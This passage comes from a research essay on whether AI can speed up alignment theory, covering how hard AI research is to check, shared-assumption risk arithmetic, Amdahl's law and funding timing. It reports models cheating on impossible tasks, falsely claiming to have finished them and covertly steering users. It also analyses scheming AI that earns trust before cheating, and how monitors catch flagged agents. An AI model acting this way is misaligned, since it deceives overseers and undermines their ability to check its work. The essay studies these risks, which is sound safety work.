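Bowkis and colleagues point to signs of this in models from the spring of 2026. When testers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. People could easily catch these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, but in alignment research they often wouldn't know the right answer.

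The argument is a forecast, and nobody has yet measured whether reviewed AI research on alignment contains more hidden errors than reviewed human research. The evidence on human reviewers is discouraging, though. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. They want companies to plant flaws in agents' work and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

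Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design a better one. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may learn little about honesty. To find out whether the skill carried over, people would have to judge the new test, which is the task they were already struggling with.

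The alternative is scalable oversight, using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue about a claim until they narrow their disagreement to a single step of the argument, and a person decides who is right about that step. Debate works best when the claim follows logically from the steps. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods can handle a safety assessment, which has to combine many uncertain results that may all be wrong for the same reason.

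### Ten tests that share an assumption

Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. They run ten tests. A safe model passes each test with a probability of 0.9, and a scheming model passes each with a probability of 0.3. The new model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the probability that it is scheming falls to

*(0.2 × 0.3¹⁰) / (0.2 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.000004*

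This is about 0.0004%, or one chance in 240,000, and most people would consider the model safe.

Now suppose the tests all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the persona selection model, which holds roughly that training picks out one of the characters a model has learned to imitate. Say there is a 10% chance that the theory is false and that, if it is, a scheming model passes the tests as often as a safe one. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten is then

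*0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035*

Putting this figure in place of 0.3¹⁰ in the earlier formula gives

*(0.2 × 0.035) / (0.2 × 0.035 + 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.024*

The risk is about 2.4%, nearly 6,000 times the earlier estimate, even though every test was correct on its own terms and the model passed all of them.

More tests of the same kind hardly help:

| Tests passed | Risk if the tests are independent | Risk with a 10% chance of a false shared assumption |
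|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

One test that did not depend on the theory would be much more useful. If it had the same pass rates and the model passed, the risk would fall from 2.4% to about 0.8%. An AI workforce that can produce a hundred theory-dependent tests overnight is therefore less valuable than it seems, unless it also finds or tests the assumptions those tests share.

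The risk also depends heavily on the 10% chance that the theory is false. If that chance were 1%, the risk would be about 0.25%, and if it were 30%, the risk would be about 7%. Experiments that assume the theory is true can't be used to estimate this chance, and people may not know that the tests share an assumption. A shared assumption can also suddenly become false. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable.

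Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that capture most of its findings. People could examine these more carefully and would have fewer hidden connections to worry about. Developers could score the condensed version by whether a different agent could use it to predict the original papers' conclusions. This would show whether the summary was faithful, but a faithful summary would repeat any mistake the original papers shared.

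### Carlsmith's case for automation

Carlsmith agrees that checking is a central difficulty, but he thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. He also thinks they may have little choice, because if AI speeds up work on making AI more capable while safety still depends on a few comparatively slow people, those people will probably run out of time. They might avoid this if alignment turned out to be easy or governments held AI development back for long enough, but he does not want to count on either.

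His plan needs an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers, which he thinks is much easier to make safe than a superintelligence. Anyone who could build a safe superintelligence directly could also build this modest system, so aiming for it first should not make the problem harder. It might also be the only route that works, because people might be able to build the modest system but need its help to build a safe superintelligence.

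He distinguishes between checking an output and checking the process that produced it. To judge a textbook on string theory, you could work through the physics, or you could find out who wrote it and whether other physicists had reviewed it. People usually do some of both. A detective might believe a suspect's detailed alibi partly because the suspect does not seem clever enough to have made it up, but a superintelligence would be clever enough, so the same alibi from it would be very weak evidence.

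Checking an AI's process mainly means finding out how the AI behaves on tasks that people can't judge. Suppose physicists can grade problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three. They could train an AI on level one, test whether it does honest, competent work on level two, and use the result as evidence about level three. If they could also see from the AI's internal workings that it was trying to give the right answer, they could rely less on checking the answer.

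Carlsmith expects the difficulty of checking research to vary by field. Research is easiest to check when the goal is to raise a score. Next comes what he calls normal science, including mathematics and most experimental alignment research, in which experiments or formal methods eventually settle most disputes. Conceptual research, such as attempts to formalize agency, is hardest to check because people can only think and argue about it, as in philosophy, and they often fail to agree.

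He therefore wants to automate experimental alignment research first and use the extra labour to improve the methods for checking conceptual work. For example, researchers could train an AI without showing it some recent results in string theory, then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory unaided, can reach the right answers with the AI's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether an AI helps people find them.

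Handing alignment research to AI may sound circular, since it uses AI to learn how to trust AI. Carlsmith replies that building an AI that can do physics doesn't require doing a lot of physics, and that building one that can do conceptual alignment research may likewise not require many conceptual breakthroughs. He is only cautiously optimistic about this.

So far, developers have mostly carried out the first half of his plan. Automated alignment researchers can already improve scores on known failures, but Anthropic chose those failures partly because they had public benchmarks, which hard-to-supervise tasks lack. There is much less evidence that improving these scores helps people judge conceptual work.

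A reader of Carlsmith's essay raised a problem that is especially relevant to theory. If you ask an AI whether a paper is missing an important idea and it suggests one, you can usually tell whether the suggestion is good, but if it replies that nothing is missing, you can't easily check. Carlsmith answered that other sciences have the same difficulty, so companies will have strong commercial reasons to solve it. This is fair for AI that is trying to help, though a drug company can recover from a missed idea more easily than people who rely on a flawed safety theory.

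A scheming AI would make all of this harder, because it could behave well on the level-two problems to gain people's trust and then cheat on level three. It could also withhold its best ideas, and people might never notice. Carlsmith thinks people might still get useful research from a scheming AI, but he finds the prospect frightening and thinks it would probably require very strong ways of checking the research itself.

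He also warns about more ordinary obstacles. Alignment is a young field, so developers have few examples of excellent work for AI to learn from and few experts to give it feedback. Even an AI as good as those experts would not be enough if companies gave it too little time or computing power.

### The last alignment task

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, objects that fully automating alignment research is a contradiction in terms. If people build an AI to do all future alignment research and then stop taking part, building that AI is their last piece of alignment research, and nothing they do afterwards can change whether they aligned it successfully.

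He considers one exception, in which the AI could get more human input by accurately simulating people and asking the simulations what they think. But nobody can do this today. A less accurate simulation would rely on what the AI had learned about people, which is the kind of thing developers might have got wrong when they tried to align it.

Keeping real people involved might not be enough either. In October 2026 Conitzer attended an event where a working group tried to list the conditions under which it would be reasonable to let AI improve itself. The suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to preventing the AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the participants were imagining completely different futures. In the most extreme of these, the AI thinks in concepts that people cannot grasp, so they could not understand the choices they were asked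 to give an opinion on.

Conitzer's objection is strong against any plan in which people drop out entirely, but weaker against Carlsmith's, which does not require that. People could let automated research proceed, review the results as they arrived and step in when they saw a problem. They would have to be able to recognise the problem, and at companies where people already read roughly one transcript in a million, this supervision could easily become a formality.

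The objection also leaves open how hard the last task is. Conitzer doubts that people can do it well when they do not understand the futures they are trying to avoid. Carlsmith thinks aligning a human-level researcher is much easier than aligning a superintelligence. If he is right, calling the plan a contradiction exaggerates the problem, because people would have replaced a very hard task with a more manageable one, though they would still have to complete it without relying on the AI they were trying to build.

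### Handing over theory

Theory has one large advantage over experiments in a handover. You can trust an agent's proof if Lean has checked it, even if the agent is scheming. Before you can trust its experiment, you need to know that it used suitable data, reported all of its runs and did not tamper with the score.

As a result, Bowkis and colleagues' five reasons hardly apply to proofs. Lean's kernel rejects an invalid step no matter how persuasive, unusual, long or hard to follow the proof is. It also rejects an invalid proof even if agents with the same blind spot all believe it.

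All five problems return when the agent writes the definitions. Suppose developers ask it to define what it means for an AI to keep its goal. Training would favour definitions that experts find natural, even ones with a serious omission. Copies of the same model might all overlook that omission, and the best definition might use concepts that people find too strange to judge. If the agent were scheming, it could offer a definition that both it and an honest AI would satisfy, along with a flawless proof.

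A good theorem could still make a safety assessment much simpler. Bowkis and colleagues note that the fewer pieces of evidence an assessment needs, the easier they are to combine. A theorem could replace ten overlapping studies with one statement and a list of assumptions that people could examine one at a time. However, the risk that those assumptions are wrong would remain. Suppose a theorem shows that a model cannot scheme if a formal description of it is accurate, and there is a 10% chance that the description is wrong in a way that makes the theorem irrelevant. If the risk was 20% beforehand, it is now

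*0.1 × 0.2 = 2%*

This risk is almost the same as the risk after ten tests that share an assumption. A longer proof, or a second proof about the same description, would not reduce it. To reduce it, someone would have to compare the description with the real network.

The theory that would help most with a handover is a theory of generalization, meaning how what an AI learns in training carries over to new situations. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that nobody has a satisfactory one, and he thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He wants automated research to produce new theories and, step by step, the safety cases for more capable models. Bowkis and colleagues name a detailed understanding of generalization as one of the two ways to find out whether training an agent on easy tasks has made it reliable on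 hard ones.

If both are right, people may need an AI's help to develop the theory that would tell them when to trust the AI. They could escape this circle if the theory made predictions they could test on existing models, such as which small networks will behave differently outside their training. Such tests would follow Carlsmith's approach of starting where feedback is good. They would provide real evidence, but the theory would still have to hold for models far more capable than the ones tested. Christiano favors developing such a theory now partly because AI's conceptual work may still be unreliable when people need it.

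### A test for deferral

To tell whether a plan to have AI do the theory is deferral, you can ask who judges the definitions, whether people must already trust the AI, and whether they would notice a wrong answer in time. The table applies these questions to four tasks.

| Task for the AI | Who judges the definitions? | Must people already trust the AI? | Would they notice a wrong answer in time? |
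|---|---|---|---|
| Proving the theorem about natural latents | The researchers who stated it | No, because Lean checks the proof | Yes, before anyone relies on it |
| Writing a specification for a power-grid controller | Engineers who know how grids fail | Only partly, because they can search the draft for gaps | Usually, in trials with a backup controller |
| Defining what it means for an AI to keep its goal | A few experts, who may share a mistaken view | To a large extent, because they may not see what is missing | Perhaps only when a more capable AI behaves badly |
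| Deciding whether the next model is safe | Mostly other AI systems, if the handover is complete | Yes | Perhaps only after deployment |

Asking an AI to prove a stated theorem is not deferral, even if nobody knows how to prove it. Asking it to define goal-keeping is deferral if people plan to accept whatever definition sounds best. They defer less if they decide beforehand what the definition must achieve, ask other AI systems to find counterexamples, and test it on networks whose behaviour they can observe. They would still be relying on AI, but they would have several chances to discover any mistakes.

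Noticing a mistake in time is probably the hardest part. Companies can sometimes catch a misbehaving agent quickly. In an OpenAI incident described by Pistillo and colleagues, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run after two and a half hours. But this system could become overloaded. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 transcripts a week, they would need almost two years to get through them.

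A bad definition would not trigger a monitor. The mistake that Axiom's agents exposed in John Walter's 1986 proof had been in print for 40 years, but it did no serious harm because nobody was using the result to control anything dangerous. If a company used a mistaken definition to approve one model, and that model then helped approve the next, the mistake could cause serious harm within months.

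More time would help people look for such mistakes. In November Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, even allowing for the companies' "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

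Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. That willingness is essential, but it would not help with the kind of failure Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which the research is mistaken and nothing looks wrong.

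## How far faster proofs change the odds

In all six cases, AI sped up some of the work and left the rest about as slow as before.

| Case | What AI sped up | What still held the work back | How people caught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major theorems | Proving agreed statements and formalizing proofs | Understanding the proofs and checking the formal statements | Lean checked every step, and mathematicians compared the formal statements with the agreed ones |
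| Natural latents | Finding a proof, better constants and a counterexample | Choosing the concept and judging how much the theorem matters | Lean checked the proof, and a researcher connected it to a separate human translation |
| Safeguarded AI | Proofs about software | Specifications, and measurements of the physical world | Proof checkers, human review, and tests comparing real programs with their models |
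| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Designing and testing estimators | Finding the structure in trained networks | Comparing estimates with sampled results |
| Automated alignment researchers | Experiments with a numerical score | Choosing questions and designing scores | Hidden benchmarks, audits and searches for cheating |
| Handing over alignment research | Day-to-day research at AI companies | Judging whether the research is right | AI monitors, with people reading a few of the flagged transcripts |

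Most of the remaining tasks need a measurement or a judgement that no program can score. ARC's work is a partial exception, since a computer could score an explanation of a trained network if somebody found one. How much AI helps a whole programme depends on how much of the work remains slow.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl described what happens when a computer runs only part of a program faster. The same arithmetic applies to research. If AI accelerates a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, then

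*total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

If AI can do 60% of a programme that would take humans ten years, and do it 100 times faster, six of those years shrink to about three weeks. The other four years remain, so the total speed-up is only about 2.5 times. If AI can accelerate 90% of the work by the same factor, one year of human work remains and the speed-up is about 9.2 times. Even an infinitely fast AI could speed up the programme by at most 2.5 times in the first case and 10 times in the second.

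A 100-fold speedup is realistic for crisp tasks. Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, about 170 times faster than the five years Buzzard's grant allowed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) describes the leading systems as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. The value of *p* for an alignment programme matters more and is much less certain.

AI companies already run into this limit. Pistillo and colleagues quote a report from Anthropic that around 80% of the time in Claude's sessions is spent waiting for a person. If Claude did its own part instantly, the sessions would finish only 1.25 times as fast, while removing the waiting would make them five times as fast. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to chip design. If writing a design takes 20% of the time, doing it 20 times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times as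 fast.

Each step of automation also brings a bigger gain than the last. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the speed-up from 2 to 2.5, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it from 4.8 to 9.2. This gives people a strong reason to hand over the last few tasks. In a theory programme, those include the definitions, and handing them over means deferring to the AI unless people can tell whether it got them right.

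Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, builds a model of human effort with the same structure. A project consists of *E* decisions, and the effort it takes from people is

*H = (ν + v + c + d) × E*

Here ν is the share of decisions in which the AI can't predict what people want, so somebody has to tell it. The other letters are the average human effort per decision spent verifying the AI's work, correcting it and dividing up the task. A proof checker can bring the verification effort, *v*, close to zero and reduce the correction effort, *c*, but people still have to say what they want proved. For example, if ν is 0.3 and the other terms add up to 0.2, a project with 1,000 decisions takes 500 units of human effort, and 300 would remain even if the other terms fell to zero.

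Liang acknowledges that this conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. The conclusion could fail if an AI learned what people wanted as the project went on, or if one high-level decision settled many smaller ones, as a good definition of "goal" might do for agent theory.

Amdahl's law may also be too strict, because it assumes that more of one kind of work can't make up for less of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats AI research as a range of tasks, some of which only people can do, and allows limited substitution between them. The amount of substitution depends on a number σ between 0 and 1. If people concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, and AI does the others almost without limit, these assumptions give a maximum speed-up of

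*(1 − p)^(−1/(1 − σ))*

With *p* = 0.6, the limit is close to 2.5 if σ is near 0, and 6.25 if σ is 0.5. In agent theory, researchers might substitute proofs for judgement by having AI work out the consequences of twenty definitions instead of thinking hard about which one to pursue, but nobody knows how much this would help.

### How the deadline changes

The AI that speeds up theory also brings transformative AI closer. Suppose transformative AI would be 15 years away if people did all the research, but is five years away because AI helps. With a speed-up of 2.5, those five years yield about 12 years' worth of theory, less than the 15 people would have done alone. With a speed-up of 9.2, they yield about 46. A programme that needs 30 years of human work would succeed only with the speed-up of 9.2.

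In general, the amount of theory that people can finish before the deadline is

*years without AI's help × (speed-up of theory / speed-up of AI development)*

AI improves a programme's position only if it speeds up the theory more than it speeds up AI development. The table gives the break-even point for several deadlines, assuming AI does its share of the theory 100 times faster.

| Years left, instead of 15 | Speed-up the theory needs | Share of the work AI must accelerate |
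|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 34% |
| 5 | 3 | 67% |
| 3 | 5 | 81% |
| 1 | 15 | 94% |

Researchers disagree about how much AI will accelerate its own development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists models that reach opposite conclusions, along with a critique of the models and their data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters gave an 18% chance that AI could soon make six years' worth of progress in two if it became better than human researchers at month-long projects. That is the same factor of three as in the example. More recently, METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably with some help from AI (cited by Pistillo and colleagues). If a factor of two applied to the whole deadline, a theory programme with *p* = 0.6 would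 come out slightly ahead, with about 18 years' worth of work instead of 15.

Computers can probably score a larger share of the tasks in AI development than in alignment theory, which makes AI development easier to accelerate. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that the difficulty of judging research also slows work on AI capabilities. But he warns that AI able to automate science in general may arrive too late to help with alignment.

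Theorists still have reason to use AI. If the deadline is five years away whatever they do, AI lets them do 12 years' worth of work instead of five. The comparison with 15 years matters to people who could speed up or slow down AI development, including those who want to speed it up because better AI would help alignment research.

A constant speed-up is also a simplification. If AI gave no help for three years and then made research 9.2 times faster for two, the total would be about 21 years' worth of theory, most of it from the last two years. Each year the deadline was pushed back would then add about nine more years' worth, so a delay helps a theory programme more after AI has become good at most of its work.

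### Work that more agents cannot speed up

Some research has to happen in sequence. The older essay *a note about differential technological development* gives an example in which alignment requires 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on in parallel. The other 100 form four lines of thought that each take 25 years, however many people help. If advanced AI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer leaves only 24 years, which makes success impossible even if the change gets all the parallel work finished.

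The essayist thinks theory needs more of this serial work than experiments do. Many people can observe an AI's behaviour at once, but a field may have to spend years building on slightly wrong concepts before a new generation knows enough to replace those concepts. A commenter objected that engineering can progress very quickly when enough people work on it, as in wartime. Another replied that alignment was not yet a well-specified engineering problem.

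Recent experiments with large teams of AI agents support both sides. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem again in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster than the dozens of agents that produced the first version. But the larger team ran a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements used and 47 lemmas from the earlier project. An alignment programme would have to produce its own list, which is much of the serial work.

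Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, found that agents sharing a directory solved as many puzzles as four times as many agents working separately. A team of four agents also shrank a program for recognising handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, beating the previous record of 2,461. However, separate agents may do better when there is no clear measure of progress, as is usual in conceptual research. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents will make AI dramatically more capable.

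A serial task still takes less time if the thinker is faster. An AI that could do the conceptual work at ten times human speed would finish a 25-year line of thought in two and a half years. New models also appear every few months, so a field might not have to wait a generation for a fresh view. However, models trained on the same papers may inherit the same bad concepts. These gains depend on AI becoming good at the fuzzy tasks. Until it does, adding more agents to prove theorems will do little to shorten the serial work.

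### Three conditions for success

Finishing the proofs is only one condition for success. A theory-heavy moonshot succeeds only if its definitions are right, its results arrive in time and those results apply to real AI systems. The chance of success is therefore

*P(right definitions) × P(results in time, given right definitions) × P(results apply, given both)*

If the three conditions have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, the overall chance of success is 0.4%. If AI raises the chance of getting the results in time from 0.1 to 0.8, the overall chance rises eightfold to 3.2%. Even certainty of getting the results in time would raise it only to 4%, because the other two conditions would still have a probability of 0.2 each. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real programme.

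Once proofs are easy to produce, progress on the other conditions raises the overall odds more. Doubling the chance of right definitions adds 0.4 percentage points when the middle figure is 0.1, and 3.2 points when it is 0.8.

An earlier deadline could also make the other two conditions less likely to be met, since people would have less time to revise definitions and test results on real systems. If the probability of each fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the programme's overall chance of success would be 0.8%, still twice the original figure. If each fell to 0.05, the overall chance would be 0.2%, half the original figure, even though AI had made the proofs eight times as likely to arrive in time.

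### Better definitions from cheap proofs

The calculations so far treat definitions as separate from proofs, but a failed proof can expose a bad definition. Xena gives a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and anyone who tried to prove it in Lean would soon discover the mistake.

A successful proof can also be evidence that the definitions are right. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct, presumably because most mistakes in the list of groups would have made the theorem false.

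This reasoning works because mathematicians already believed the classification. If an AI fails to prove that a system has a newly defined safety property, the definition may be wrong or the system may be unsafe. If it succeeds, the definition may still be too weak, as with the sorting program that always returned an empty list.

Even so, finding counterexamples quickly could make a large difference. Suppose there are 100 candidate definitions, two of which are right. Someone who chose at random would have a 2% chance of picking a right one. If an AI refuted 90% of the wrong ones, about ten wrong ones would be left and the chance would rise to 17%. If it refuted 99%, the chance would be 67%. Researchers would have to say what a right definition must achieve, so that the AI could test the candidates against it.

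Faster proofs can also make a theory easier to apply. In the discussion under *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, Lorell's announcement of his theorem, contributors have lowered the constant from 1,771 to below 7 and checked the result in Lean. The theorem now gives useful results for many approximate latents where the original version gave none. Another contributor used a computer proof to show that the constant must be above 2.

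AI can also make mistakes harder to notice when it translates between ordinary and formal mathematics. Xena reports that 290 of OpenAI's October results came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might assume that the main theorem had been checked.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that resolving every ambiguity in written mathematics is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This limit concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often AI mistranslates ordinary papers. Their example is more worrying in practice, because they found that OpenAI's written proof of a result about the equations of fluid motion did not correspond to the Lean proof it published. Lean's check still establishes the formal theorem,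 but anyone reading the written proof to learn why the theorem holds would be reading an argument that Lean had not checked. Agent theorists would have the same problem if they used an AI's explanation to decide which assumptions mattered.

### Stronger rivals

AI will also help approaches that need much less theory, perhaps more than it helps the moonshots. Automated researchers are already good at raising scores on tests for known alignment failures, mostly by adapting published methods. Likewise, in Liang's model, AI speeds up the use of existing knowledge much more than it speeds up frontier research.

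A backup plan matters most if the main plan fails. Take a 25% chance that other methods fail, the middle of Christiano's range for existing ones. If the moonshot's chance of success does not depend on whether they fail, it saves the situation with a probability of

*0.4% × 25% = 0.1%*

before AI speeds up its proofs, and 0.8% afterwards. If AI also halved the chance that the other methods fail, the figure would be 0.4%. The moonshot would still be four times as valuable as before, but improving the other methods would have reduced the risk by 12.5 percentage points.

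This comparison makes the rival methods look better than they are if their success is hard to verify. AI might raise their test scores without making them work on more capable systems, and then people would need the theory more than they realised. The moonshot and its rivals might also both fail, for instance because transformative AI arrives before either is ready.

### How each kind of programme fares

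AI helps formal verification the most. Engineers can often agree on properties of ordinary software worth proving, such as the absence of crashes, and AI can do most of the remaining work. Proving these properties hardly counts as a moonshot any more, and it removes much less of the risk than the original proposals promised. Verifying that an AI's decisions are safe is still a moonshot, and the main difficulty is writing the specification. Dickson and Ammann both note that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system in front of them.

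AI would help more unevenly with world modelling. It could speed up much of the work of modelling a power grid, where records go back decades. In biology, more of the time is spent on experiments. If half of a 15-year programme were spent on studies that AI could not shorten, those studies alone would take seven and a half years, and the programme would miss a five-year deadline however fast the proofs became.

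Faster proofs alone would help agent theory least, though it has the most to gain if AI becomes good at conceptual work. ARC's work on neural networks is better placed because a computer can score its estimators, whereas researchers have no comparable way to score a definition of "goal". If AI could accelerate only 40% of the work on such a definition, five years would produce about eight years' worth of progress, little more than half of what people could do in 15 years without AI. To match those 15 years in five, AI would have to take over much of the conceptual work.

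## What to fund now

People may not finish a theory of agents in five years, even with AI's help, but there is still a case for funding more work on it. In *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (April 2025), AI safety writer Vladimir Nesov expects AI to continue research that people won't have time to complete. People will direct the AI better if they already understand the research, so partial progress is valuable even on a theory that would take humans decades. Without a partial theory to hand over, they will have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

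Natural latents are a good example, because people had already stated the conjecture precisely before Lorell used AI to prove it. Nesov makes a broader claim, that even "hopelessly incomplete" programmes could help to direct a future AI, but there is much less evidence for that.

### Objections to Nesov's argument

One critic in the discussion agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory would help a future AI researcher more than nothing would, but asked how much more, since time spent on deep theory could go to testing current models or working on policy. The critic guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. Nesov offers no figure of his own, so his argument shows that unfinished theory has some value, but not that it is the best use of a grant. Funding theory takes the least away from other safety work when the money goes to people who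 wouldn't otherwise work on safety, such as pure mathematicians.

The same critic worried that current agent theory might point in the wrong direction, in which case handing it to an AI would entrench bad ideas. This danger is real, because nobody can test a definition of "goal" as quickly as Anthropic's agents tested training methods. Researchers could reduce the danger by giving the AI several competing definitions and the known counterexamples to each.

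The critic also suspected motivated reasoning, since people who have spent years on theory would like a reason to continue. Another commenter called the argument "cope". Possible bias is a good reason for funders to ask theorists what result would make them stop, though Nesov may still be right. Christiano has partly answered that question for ARC by saying that it could discover within 6 to 12 months that its approach fails.

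A more practical objection was that AI companies may never use their computing power to work on the theory. If a company's leaders don't respect a research programme, their AI agents probably won't pursue it, and the preparation will be wasted. The commenter who raised this wanted theorists to concentrate on earning credibility and developing a widely accepted account of how their work would help.

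Someone replied that company leaders matter much less than this suggests, because no company stays ahead for long. As long as one leading developer keeps selling access, outsiders can have its models work on whatever they like, and they should learn to do that well. The objector answered that once AI automates research, companies may use more computing power for their own projects than they sell, leaving outsiders unable to compete.

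For proofs, the evidence so far mostly supports the reply. Lorell does not work for an AI company, and Claude Fable, which solved five of OpenAI's ten problems, was already on sale to the public. Outsiders can evidently prove theorems without a company's whole data centre, although they need access to a good model.

### Losing access to the best models

A third participant in the 2025 discussion doubted that this access would last. Companies might withdraw a model from public sale once it became very useful for cyberattacks, or sell it only to large customers whose identity they had verified. As progress accelerated, a 90-day delay might also eventually leave outsiders as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

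Some of this happened in 2026. On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

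The damage to theory has been small so far. Outsiders could still use other models during the June withdrawal, and Lorell published his proof six weeks after it ended. The November pause applies to new models, so people can keep using the ones already on sale. But the withdrawal lasted 19 days, longer than Claude took to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. That is less than 3% of two years. If AI became good enough to finish a theory only 90 days before the deadline, the same interruption would take up about a fifth of the remaining time.

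Resolution, a new non-profit for alignment theory and experiments, expects some of the best models to remain unavailable to the public for long periods. It thinks AI companies may refuse to share them with an outside group that lacks good security, or that a government may not let them share the models at all. The reply to the lab-compute objection therefore needs a qualification, because outsiders can direct only the models that companies are willing and allowed to sell them.

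### Saving money to buy AI labour later

Access also matters to donors who are thinking of waiting. If AI will soon do research far more cheaply than people, a donor could invest the money now and hire the AI later. Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss this plan in Forethought's podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*. They think a donor who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times the original investment. Donors could then buy AI labour that fully replaces human labour, and a shortage of staff would no longer slow charities' growth.

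According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill estimates in a draft that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, an online grantmaking platform, thinks the figure should be 30 to 50%, mainly because many future donors already own shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow as fast as the money a donor saves. In its example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year supplies half of all the philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, other donors may be giving $1 trillion a year, so the donor's share will be about 1%.

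This comparison assumes that a donor's influence depends on their share of the total. That seems roughly right for theory today, when a few good researchers compete for a few grants. It would be less accurate if AI could turn almost any amount of money into useful research.

AI labour might also cost more than donors expect. Clark quotes Dwarkesh Patel's argument that computing could rise to 15 times its present price once AI can do what top human workers do. Patel expects the increase to be temporary, but it could come just when donors want to spend. A donor whose savings had grown tenfold could then buy only two-thirds as much computing as today, although better models would do more with it.

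A donor also can't spend savings on an AI model that nobody will sell. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* analyzes mathematically when donors should spend, and concludes that they should probably spend more now. Its analysis allows for a "fire alarm" shortly before advanced AI arrives, after which a donor knows the arrival date and wants to spend all the remaining money. But the event that sets off the alarm might also lead a government to restrict AI models, just when the donor wants to pay for them.

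MacAskill himself worries that the plan would fail if giving well depends on lessons people can learn only one after another in the real world. He and Davidson also think that small donors have much less reason to wait. Most donors to alignment theory are small, and much of the work they could fund is slow.

### Ord on early and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord explains why the same work can be worth far more at one time than another. Early research may address the wrong problem, because people see distant dangers poorly, or it may be much easier to do with later tools. Ord thinks specific research could easily be worth less than a tenth as much if done early rather than later. But he sees reason to work early when the work changes a field's direction, improves people's skills, recruits others, or starts research whose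 stages must follow one another. Setting a better direction or recruiting people early could be worth ten times as much as doing it later.

When Ord wrote, he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. If a field grows by 20% a year, one person who joins at the start leads to about 95 people after 25 years, but fewer than two after three years. Recruitment is therefore a much weaker reason to spend early if transformative AI is close. The case for setting a good direction is still strong, because AI may soon do a great deal of work in whatever direction people choose.

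Funders shouldn't assume the deadline is close, though. In *Broad Timelines*, a more recent essay, Ord puts his median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% chance it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. He recommends keeping some long-term investments, such as foundational research and training, because they could be very valuable if AI takes longer than expected.

### Work that can wait

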